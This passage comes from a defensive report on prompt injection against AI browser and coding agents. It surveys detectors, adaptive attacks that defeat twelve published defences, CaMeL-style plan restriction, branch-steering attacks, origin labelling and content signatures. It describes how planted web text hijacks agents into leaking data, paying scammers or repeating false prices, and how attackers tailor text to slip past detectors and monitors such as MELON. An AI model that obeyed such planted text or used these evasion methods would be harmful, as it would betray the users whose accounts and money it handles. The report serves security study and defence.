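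Withholding a page also takes away the information the user needed. With PromptGuard, ChatInject succeeded in only 0.24% of trials, but the agent finished 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.90% under the same attack with no defence. Someone could harm a shop by posting an obvious injection in its reviews, so that agents with such a detector refuse to read the page.

### BrowseSafe, a detector for browser pages

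Perplexity has built a detector specifically for web pages. It began with BrowseSafe, a collection of 14,719 pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded this to 38,675 pairs of pages. Most of the pairs have injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

Each pair consists of the same page with and without the injection, so a detector can't do well just by recognizing subjects or layouts that are common in attack pages. The detector is trained to classify each page correctly and to score the attacked version higher than the clean one.

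The table shows results for pages in HTML. Half of the test pages contained an injection, so readers can calculate the share of injections caught from the accuracy Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% |

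BrowseSafe-Guard is far smaller than the others, and checking 1,000 pages with it costs about $0.18, against $19 to $181 for the large models. The comparison favours it because Perplexity trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the large models had only a written prompt. Its lead may therefore shrink on attacks from elsewhere. Its false alarm rate also rose to 5.8% for outlines of page elements, 6.1% for screenshots and 7.4% for Markdown, a plain-text format.

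Chen and colleagues moved or discarded any injection that didn't appear in all four forms of the page, including the screenshot. The benchmark therefore tests injections in visible text that a cleaning program would miss.

They also ran 15 models as agents on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection when asked only to look for one. This is a good reason to run a separate check for injections, provided the false alarms are tolerable.

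### Ten thousand false alarms for eight real cases

A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if real injections are rare. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues found about 8 injected pages in every million. Suppose a detector checks a million such pages, catches all eight and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

false alarms: 999,992 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are real: 8 ÷ (8 + 10,000) ≈ 0.08%

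A user whose agent opens 50 pages a day would get a false alarm every two days. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 8 clean pages in a million. BrowseSafe-Guard's best false-alarm rate is 1.35%, or 13,500 in a million.

A larger share of alarms would be real where attacks are more common. If one page in 100 on a forum carried an injection, the same hypothetical detector would raise about 10,000 real alarms and 9,900 false ones per million pages. The figure of 8 in a million is also a lower bound.

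False alarms are also unevenly distributed. Scans by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google showed that many pages containing the wording of an attack only discuss such attacks. A detector that reacts to this wording would especially inconvenience anyone who uses an agent to read about computer security.

Perplexity's data show the problem on pages an agent actually visited. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million distinct candidate pages, some flagged by an AI classifier and others selected for suspicious phrases. They had three large models vote twice on each page and kept those with at least four of the six votes. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed. The classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages before duplicates were removed, so even if it had found all 58,036, only about one flag in ten would have been right. The voting models also make mistakes, but probably too few to change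 that conclusion.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the software responds. Discarding the page may ruin the task, and showing users a needless warning every two days teaches them to approve warnings without reading them. Requiring confirmation only if the agent later tries to make a payment would do much less harm.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the attacks described so far were set before the test began and did not change during it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the response to each attempt and rewrites the text to get past the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used such attacks on 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which need such defences for their own products.

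Their software generated attack texts, scored the results and produced new versions of the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. Ten of the results concerned prompt injection or detectors, and the table shows six of them.

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | over 95% |
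| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

Several of these defences had looked excellent in tests against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of those attacks, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

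The MELON defence runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material. If both runs produce the same tool call, planted text probably caused it. Attacking software succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design. When the software was given this information, it wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

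The texts that detectors missed often looked harmless. One was written to look like a company rule that anyone who reschedules a meeting must delete a certain temporary file. Real workplace notes contain similar instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch this text would raise many more false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of help by setting no tight limit on computing power and, for the detectors, returning a confidence score after each attempt. Someone who leaves a comment on a forum for an agent to read gets no such score, but can download an open detector and practise on it privately before posting. The researchers tested whether the defences could be broken and did not report how much a criminal would have to spend.

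Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. That covers most of what scans of the web have found so far.

### Why more attacks don't always give better training

He and colleagues studied why training on known attacks protects so poorly against new ones. They used two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn to write injections by trial and error. On 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once in 68.75% of tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39% of tasks and produced 4,282.

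The researchers then trained models on each collection and tried three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks. They chose hard cases, tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against an undefended model. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most effective new attack hijacked. The last column is for models trained on a collection from the researchers' own program, part of PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE attacks |
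|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The gap between 19 and 11 is large, but the other differences are only one or two tasks. This is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer model, but only weak evidence that it usually makes a model less safe.

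He et al. think the attack-generating programs PISmith and RL-Hammer keep reusing a few techniques. Once a program discovers that it can tell the agent its task is already finished, it can collect rewards by rewording that claim thousands of times. Both programs encourage variety, but their measures can count a reworded attack as a new one. A model trained on the results is therefore exposed to many attacks but few techniques. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends that customers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered.

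PIPETTE rewards new techniques directly. One language model describes how each successful attack works, and software condenses the descriptions into 32 basic techniques. Another language model then judges how well these explain each new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack-writing program earns an extra reward:

novelty reward = success (1 or 0) × (1 − how well known techniques explain the attack)

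A successful attack that is 90% explained by known techniques scores 0.1, and one that is 20% explained scores 0.8. A failed attack scores zero, so the program isn't rewarded for writing strange text that has no effect. The scores depend on a model's judgement, which the researchers haven't checked against human ratings.

### How well PIPETTE resists

PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks by requiring it to make two checks in its written reasoning before it acts. The agent checks whether the latest material contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The second check could catch a planted instruction that the first one misses.

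The training also addresses the timidity caused by a single pass-or-fail score, which treats an agent that gave up the same as one that obeyed the attacker. For each token the agent writes, the software compares two probabilities:

token score = log (probability if told to ignore the planted text ÷ probability if told to obey it)

A positive score means the token belongs to the behaviour the developer wants. The agent therefore gets feedback on the particular words and actions that went wrong. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of clean tasks, up from 61.9%.

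Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in under 0.5% of trials on average for three of the four models tested, and in 2.24% for gpt-oss-20b. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could rewrite them about 250 times. The table shows how often the more effective of two such attacks succeeded on the 40 hard tasks.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
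| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 10% |

These are large improvements. On Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE also did much better than *SecOPD* (2026), another training method designed to resist adaptive attacks. The same attack succeeded against SecOPD in 30% of tasks.

The attackers were fairly weak, though. They used a small model with 4 billion parameters and general instructions that didn't mention PIPETTE. The test of MELON showed that knowing about the defense can help an attacker considerably. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget could also raise their figures. They ran only one round of attack and training, so they never searched systematically for weaknesses that the training itself might have introduced.

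A low attack success rate can result from a weak attack as easily as from a good defence. *RAISED* (2026), which studies another training method, tested its models against PISmith. In most set-ups PISmith never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. *RAISED* therefore does not count these runs as evidence of robustness, and it describes resistance to adaptive attacks as an open question.

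### Other tests and replies in 2026

The defenders' strongest reply is to combine different detection methods. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) accepts that an attacker can evade any single method, but argues for using several that work on unrelated principles, since one text would have to evade them all at once. Nasr and colleagues report that stacking detectors didn't stop their attacks, but the three open detectors they tested were similar classifiers trained on similar data. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a more varied set would stop such attacks.

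Other studies have extended the pessimistic result. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents running Qwen3-4B and concluded that tests with fixed attacks overstate how well defences work. Chen and colleagues found the same with injections from real websites. These injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven models when used unchanged. With up to 64 attempts at each task, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

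Attackers could corrupt an answer much more easily than they could trigger a forbidden action. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded in 41% of the tasks where the attacker only wanted to change the answer, and in 8% of those that required a change to files, messages or other data. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Training seems to have made both models more careful about taking actions than about repeating what they read.

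Newer models resist prompt injection better, but they still fail more often when attackers can make more queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% when the attacker used the full budget.

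*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter suited this task because a developer who knows the secret can have a program search for it, but no such program can recognise a false price for a bin collection. Code can also block a payment or a message whatever the model has decided, although *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reported in June that nobody yet knew whether such limits would survive a strong adaptive attack.

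## Restricting which sites and actions an agent may use

Developers can assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the agent can do afterwards. Google's Chrome team says it is impossible to guarantee safety inside the model, because models work by probability, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*. The team makes this point in its guidance on WebMCP, a way for websites to offer functions directly to agents.

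### Lists, caps and modes

An allow-list specifies which sites an agent may visit, which actions it may take or which recipients it may pay. Software checks each tool call against the list and either blocks calls the list doesn't cover or asks the user to approve them. If a user's bank isn't on the list for a task about a hobby forum, the agent can't open the bank's site, even if a forum post causes the model to try.

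Company administrators can limit where Chrome's agent, auto browse, may act. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* names one policy for allowed addresses and another for blocked addresses. A list of blocked addresses gives weaker protection by itself, because an attacker can register a new address that isn't on it.

A list of allowed actions can be too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, a planted instruction can still make it send private data in a plausible message. Limiting who the agent can email prevents much of this.

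A read-only agent can't click, type or send anything, which makes it safer but less useful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found this trade-off among AI browsers. A read-only agent can still leak private data through the web addresses it opens. Google therefore uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which addresses the Gemini agent that runs in its cloud may open or send information to, according to its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*.

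Spending caps limit the size of a loss. Auto browse is supposed to keep to a budget the user sets, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. A budget protects against a hijacked agent only if code enforces it. The budget should also limit total spending, since a cap of $20 per payment would let an attacker take $3 a hundred times.

An agent that browses logged out can't reach the user's accounts. Google's cloud agent gets part of this benefit by handing its browser to the user whenever it reaches a sign-in page. The user signs in, returns control and can clear the saved login later. This agent gains access to accounts as the user grants it, while an agent in the user's own browser may start with a dozen already signed in. After the user signs in, though, planted text can make the agent misuse that session like any other.

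### A plan written before the agent reads anything

Allow-lists usually apply the same permissions throughout a task. A stricter design lets the agent take only the steps the user's request needs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who recommend several such designs. All of these designs deliberately prevent the agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

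CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is one worked-out example. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on his 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and chooses the tools, but never sees a web page or an email. A reader processes the untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the reader's output under a name, so the planner can refer to the output without seeing it.

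The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in the 2023 proposal. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The planner chooses the right steps, but the reader takes the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with another and receive the document without adding a step to the plan.

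In CaMeL, the planner writes the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, it might look like this:

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
name    = reader("document Bob asked for", notes)
address = reader("Bob's email address", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs this program and records where each value came from. Since `address` came from `notes`, which an outsider may have edited, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before the last step, it checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the user already trusts the address, the message goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user. The interpreter also records who may read each piece of data, so a policy can stop a confidential file from reaching someone without access to it.

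### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted input determine which steps the program contains, their order and the conditions for taking them. If the user asks for a summary of a forum thread, an instruction in one of the posts to open the user's bank website has no effect, because the plan has no step for opening it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the attack's wording, so repeatedly rewriting the post wouldn't help the attacker.

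CaMeL depends on several assumptions. The user's request must come from the user, so a "Summarize with AI" link that fills in the prompt would get around it. The interpreter and the tools must work correctly. To protect data as well as steps, someone must also write good policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL researchers acknowledge is a burden. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also objects that Python lets a value change type and lets errors redirect a program, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

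Untrusted data can also influence which planned steps the agent takes. Suppose a user asks an agent to sign up for garden-waste collection if it costs less than £60. The plan is to read the price, compare it with £60, and either subscribe or stop. If the real charge is £90 but an attacker plants a sentence giving it as £10, the agent subscribes. The attacker has added no instruction, and control-flow integrity still holds.

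Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that work from the screen, and built two attacks against the adapted system. The planner can't see the page, so it routinely includes a step to find and dismiss a cookie banner. In the first attack, an advert that imitates a cookie banner can attract that click and take the agent to the attacker's site.

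The second attack changes the pixels of an advert so that the model reading the screen gives a false location for a button and a plausible explanation for it. Foerster and colleagues designed these attacks to test two likely defences, comparing the model's answer with the page's code and having a second model check it. They argue that any such defence will work only some of the time. A rule can check the recipient of an email, but the screen coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do.

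*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes tighter limits on each branch of the plan. If the user has approved a map of the site, code checks each request's type, address and form fields against what the branch allows. In the garden-waste example, the agent could submit only the council's sign-up form on the branch for subscribing. That would stop it from sending the user's details elsewhere, but would not reveal that the price was false.

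*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a further extension for agents that assign work to other agents. In this design, untrusted text can't enter the instructions that one agent gives another, so a planted comment couldn't create a "critic" agent with orders to approve malicious code. The comment could still influence which of the planned requests the first agent makes.

### The cost in completed tasks

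The CaMeL researchers say their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo, where tools have clear functions and named inputs. Websites are harder to plan for because CaMeL's planner has to anticipate what might appear, whereas an ordinary agent looks at the page after every click and then decides what to do next.

Foerster and colleagues measured the effect on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. If an unrestricted agent completed 70 tasks out of 100, the restricted one would complete about 40 at best. Smaller open models improved by up to 19%, so a detailed plan may help weaker agents even though it lowers the performance of stronger ones.

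The task is difficult because the plans are large. On average, each contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that a given run never used.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the restricted agent performs. Foerster and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, but a user may not be able to tell which attempt was right. They also left out CaMeL's policies on data, so the loss comes only from fixing the plan in advance. Adding those policies could cause more refusals or more requests for approval.

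### A same-origin policy for agents

Wang and colleagues let the agent plan as it goes and check only whether it is moving data from one website to another. To measure how often agents leak data between sites, they had agents complete a task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then a second task on a page imitating X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where planted text asked for that information. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the violation rates exclude partial leaks.

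ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in about two-thirds of 150 runs. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked it in 3% to 42% of runs on the Reddit pages, depending on the kind of data. On the Google Forms pages, it leaked the data in 81% to 100% of runs, probably because forms exist to collect information and the attacker controlled the whole form. When software rewrote the planted text after each attempt, the Reddit range rose to 31% to 73%.

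Even without an attack, BrowserOS copied private data from a framed page into the outer site every time the user asked for a summary there. It never copied the data between them when the two pages were separate and neither contained planted text.

The remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin. New text inherits the labels of the data behind it, so an average of three bank transactions carries the bank's label. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard applies this rule:

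ask the user if any origin label on the text differs from the origin of the page

If the agent tries to paste a bank balance into a forum reply, the software pauses and shows the user the names of both sites. The user can approve the transfer, since people sometimes want to copy an address or an order number to another site.

Working out which data the new text came from is difficult. Labelling it with every site the agent has visited would be safe but would cause constant false alarms. SOPGuard instead prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier data it used. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with human labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from up to ten sites.

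This makes SOPGuard easier to add to an existing browser than CaMeL, but part of the check depends on a model that may have been fooled by planted text. Wang and colleagues tested this weakness by planting text meant to make the model treat the current page as the only source. Fixed versions of the text had almost no effect. Versions refined by software through trial and error raised the violation rate slightly but needed many more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

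Apart from those adaptive attacks, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero. It increased running time by 2% to 6% and did not measurably reduce task completion. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 32.4% with SOPGuard and 32.8% without it. The overhead is far lower than in the CaMeL experiment, though the benchmarks differ and SOPGuard does not prevent harmful actions within a single site.

The researchers also tried five injection detectors on the same kinds of pages. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the pages with planted text. WebSentinel missed at most 1% but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of the clean pages. SOPGuard avoids this problem because it checks where the data came from, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

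Origins are broad, however. A private project on GitHub and a public GitHub comment have the same origin, so the rule would let an agent copy text from one to the other.

### Chrome's design

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a mix of fixed rules and model checks. The main Gemini model reads pages and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content, so an attacker can't address it directly. If the critic rejects the action, the main model makes a new plan, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

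The critic still has to make a judgement with little information. Parker doesn't list the metadata the critic receives, but if it includes a web address or a button's label, the attacker may have written some of it. The critic would also have trouble with an action that looks reasonable, such as buying a phone case that the agent chose because of a planted claim.

Chrome's other main defence limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. For example, an agent might be allowed only to read a recipe site, but to both read and act on a grocery site. The design keeps a list of sites for each level of access, and the component that approves new sites receives no page content. The browser withholds frames from unrelated sites, so instructions in an advert might never reach the model. A fixed check also requires any address the model writes to be a known public one, which makes it harder to hide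 private data in the address.

According to Parker, Google's first version implemented only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found about two months later that Gemini could read a frame from another site.

Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password. The model never sees the password. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message. This is a weaker promise because the software must first recognise the action as a purchase or a message, and some of the checks rely on a model.

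*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same main design and several controls for companies. Rules that stop employees from leaking confidential data can now also apply to their agents, and Chrome's history marks the background pages an agent opened. Berschadski doesn't say whether Chrome now enforces the separate list of read-only sites.

Google's cloud agent has a further check for users who have chosen "Always allow" for a site or tool. Before an action that changes something, another agent compares the original request, the steps so far and the exact action, and can still require confirmation if the action would have a serious effect. Without this check, permission granted for one routine purchase could cover a fraudulent one later.

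*Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites that Google built to test auto browse. The agent opens a real address, such as YouTube's, but receives a copy from Google's test system. Engineers can plant instructions in the text, images or accessibility labels at any step. Parker writes that Google uses attack success rates to guide its work but doesn't give the rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each layer of defense contributes.

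### The fake licence and a sample policy

The $3 licence for a fake Python library shows how several sensible rules can all permit the same fraud. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent with the invented policy below to fix an installation error. The agent finds the scam page and tries to pay through the Stripe checkout.

| Rule | Setting | Result for the $3 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sites the agent may read | Any public page | Allowed |
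| Sites where it may act | Code host, package registry, Stripe | Allowed |
| Accounts | Logged in to the code host only | Allowed if the checkout needs no login |
| Spending cap | $20 per payment, $50 per day | Allowed |
| Payment recipients | The developer's web hosting company | Refused |
| Confirmation | Every payment | Not reached |

The first rule has to be loose because fixes for software errors appear in forum posts and on personal sites. Limiting the agent to official documentation would have blocked the scam page, but also many pages that could solve the problem.

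The second rule allows the payment because the developer's hosting company also uses Stripe. Stripe handles payments for many sellers, so permitting its site permits the scammer's checkout too. The spending cap has no effect on such a small charge.

The recipient list stops the payment because it names the seller rather than the payment processor. It would also have to cover cryptocurrency, since the scam page accepted ether too. If the agent can run scripts, the rule must apply to any script that could send money, or the attacker can use a script instead.

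Without the recipient list, the developer would have to decide whether to approve the payment. A confirmation request showing $3 and an unfamiliar seller might make them suspicious, but the agent would probably have told them that the library needed a licence key, and $3 is a believable price for one.

CaMeL would probably stop the payment earlier. Before the agent read the page, CaMeL would write a plan to fix the installation error. That plan would be unlikely to include a purchase, and the page couldn't add one. If the developer had told the agent to buy any licence it needed, the plan would include a payment, and the outcome would again depend on the policy on recipients. SOPGuard might not react, because the scam doesn't need data from another website.

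### Attacks through permitted sites

Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *IPI-proxy* that companies that restrict their agents to approved domains can still be exposed to injections. Any comment field, wiki page or outside widget on those domains could contain an injection if an attacker can write to it. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues supports this, since outsiders had planted the instructions on 37% of the affected hosts in Common Crawl.

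The usual tests miss this risk because they put attacks on mock pages, which a restricted agent can't open. *IPI-proxy* sits between the agent and the approved sites, and inserts attacks into real pages before passing them on. The tool has 820 attack texts from six earlier collections, three ways to disguise them and six places to put them, for 14,760 combinations. The paper doesn't report how often agents obeyed the attacks, so it supports the argument about exposure but can't be used to estimate the risk.

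Permitted sites can also take actions for the agent. Amazon's assistant placed the order that Atlas could not, so a rule that blocks purchases needs to cover messages to such assistants. An allow-list of form fields wouldn't help much, because a chat box accepts any request in ordinary language.

### Approval out of habit

When a task requires a site or action outside the allow-list, the agent either refuses or asks the user. Developers can reduce refusals by having the agent ask more often, but this adds to the fatigue that leads people to approve requests without reading them. The CaMeL researchers list this fatigue among their design's limits. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing attack when he was tired from jet lag.

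Neither Willison nor the CaMeL passages he quotes give a rate for this. SOPGuard's zero doesn't supply one either, because Wang and colleagues count a transfer that the user approves as authorised. With real users, the share of attacks that end in a leak would be roughly

leak rate = share of attacks that reach the prompt × share of those prompts the user approves

Much of the protection depends on the user. If, hypothetically, 60% of attacks reached the approval prompt and users approved half of them, 30% of all attacks would still succeed.

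Fewer and more informative prompts should help. Google's design for its cloud agent avoids interrupting routine research and asks users to confirm actions with serious effects. Parker also says Google will adjust Chrome's limits on sites to reduce unnecessary friction. Both aims are sensible, but neither post includes data on how often users see a prompt or how they respond. Users also face other interruptions. The Decoder cites a December 2025 test by The Verge in which AI browsers kept asking questions or making mistakes even on simple jobs, such as ordering shoes.

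### False answers

None of these limits stops an agent from giving a corrupted answer. If someone plants a claim on the council's page that garden-waste collection is free, the agent can repeat it without breaking any rule. CaMeL's interpreter would correctly record that the claim came from the council's page, but that record can't show whether the council wrote the claim.

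## Proving where web content comes from

Provenance is verifiable information about who published a piece of content and whether anyone has altered it since. For example, when an agent reads on a council's website that garden-waste collection costs £52 a year, it could be relying on the council or on a stranger who added the figure.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, set out how an ideal reader would respond to an outside claim. For a question with two possible answers, their formula reduces to

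odds after = odds before × r ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the probability that the source is right. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that collection is free (odds of 1 to 4) and then reads that it is. If the claim comes from a council that is right 95% of the time, the odds rise 19-fold and the probability reaches 83%. If it comes from a stranger who is right half the time, the probability stays at 20%. An impostor wants the agent to apply the council's r to the impostor's claim. Provenance can prevent that mistake, although it can't show how reliable the council is.

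### How a signature works

The usual tool is a digital signature. The council's software generates two related keys, which are very large numbers. The council keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. Signing and checking a page then takes four steps:

1. **Hash.** The council's software runs the page through a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different number.
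2. **Sign.** The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and sends it with the page.
3. **Publish the key.** The council puts its public key where others can find it, such as a fixed address on its website.
4. **Verify.** The agent's software hashes the page it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. In this example, the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the page's hash is 4. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

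signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

check = 16³ mod 33 = 4

The check returns the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone changes £52 to £0 after the council signs the page, the hash might become 9. The check still returns 4, and the mismatch reveals the change. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to do it with today's computers.

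The agent's software has to verify the page before converting it to plain text or an outline, because conversion changes the content and therefore the hash. Sites that add different adverts or recommendations for each visitor would have to sign every version they send, or sign only the fixed parts.

A valid signature links the page to a key, but anyone can generate a key and call it the council's. The agent needs separate evidence that the key belongs to the council. It might find the key on a domain it already knows to be the council's, or rely on a certificate from an organisation it trusts.

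### Secure connections and signed files

Most websites already prove which domain a visitor has reached. When a browser opens an https address, the server shows that it holds the private key for a certificate naming that domain. Encryption then stops others on the network from reading or changing the page in transit. The proof of domain applies only to the connection, so a saved copy of the page doesn't include it.

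That matters because some agents get a page's text from a search company or an extraction service instead of the site itself. The secure connection then shows only that the text came from the service. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) examines a similar problem with relays that pass messages between an agent and the company running its model. A relay can alter the model's response even if every connection is secure, so the paper proposes that the company sign its responses. Similarly, an agent could still check a council's signature on a page it got through a search company, provided the search company passed on the original page.

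Content Credentials offer this kind of proof for media files. They follow a standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For example, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a photo. The record contains details of the tool that made the photo and any edits, along with a hash of the content that lets software detect later changes. Some cameras and image editors already attach these records.

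Anyone can strip the provenance record from a file, and many platforms remove such data when users upload photos, so a missing record isn't evidence of forgery. The record also covers only the file, so a genuine photo can appear beside a false price. Most of the planted instructions that researchers have found were in headers and page text, which a photo's credentials don't protect.

### Labels for text that outsiders wrote

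A signature on a whole forum page shows that the forum served it, but not who wrote each comment. Site owners could instead mark the parts they can't vouch for. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built on such labels. Before the agent sees a page, software replaces every marked part with a placeholder such as "user comment".

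If the task depends on the missing text, the agent sends a question about it to an isolated model, which can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. If a comment contained an instruction to open the user's bank website, none of these answers could pass that instruction to the agent.

Nikolić and colleagues ran 100 tasks, half of which required text from outsiders, on ten websites they had built. Agents using three recent models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, but the median cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, which the researchers attribute to less cluttered pages. In a separate test, none of the strengthened versions of WASP's attacks succeeded.

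Masking caused more trouble on a working copy of GitLab. The agent couldn't answer questions such as which feature a user had requested, because the answer was free text. It could complete these tasks when the isolated model was allowed to return text that the user had approved, but the protection then depended on the user spotting a malicious passage.

An attacker can still make the isolated model give a false answer in the permitted format. If the agent is choosing between several projects, a false "yes" may make it act on the attacker's project. Nikolić and colleagues limit the damage by querying the model separately about each comment, so that one comment can't change how the model reads the others.

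Labelling takes little work, since 15 to 30 rules per site covered the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. For sites without labels, the researchers removed all the text from the page and had a model guess the labels from its structure. Their figures imply that the model missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and roughly 10% on GitLab. An attacker needs only one unmasked comment box, so guessed labels can't guarantee protection.

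Chrome has begun testing a simpler label for websites that offer functions to agents through WebMCP. A site can mark a function's output as untrusted if the output includes text from users or outside sources (Google Chrome, 2026). In September 2026, WebMCP was in an origin trial, which lets developers try an experimental feature on live sites.

In its companion guidance for agent developers, Google Chrome (2026) recommends Spotlighting for the marked output. Spotlighting is weaker than masking because the model still reads the text, and adaptive attacks usually get past it.

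Attackers may also forge labels that reach the model as text. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted text imitated the software's own page data. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes signing the parts of a prompt so that software can verify where each begins and ends. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a model architecture that carries the text's source as a separate signal.

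### Machine-directed content and domain scores

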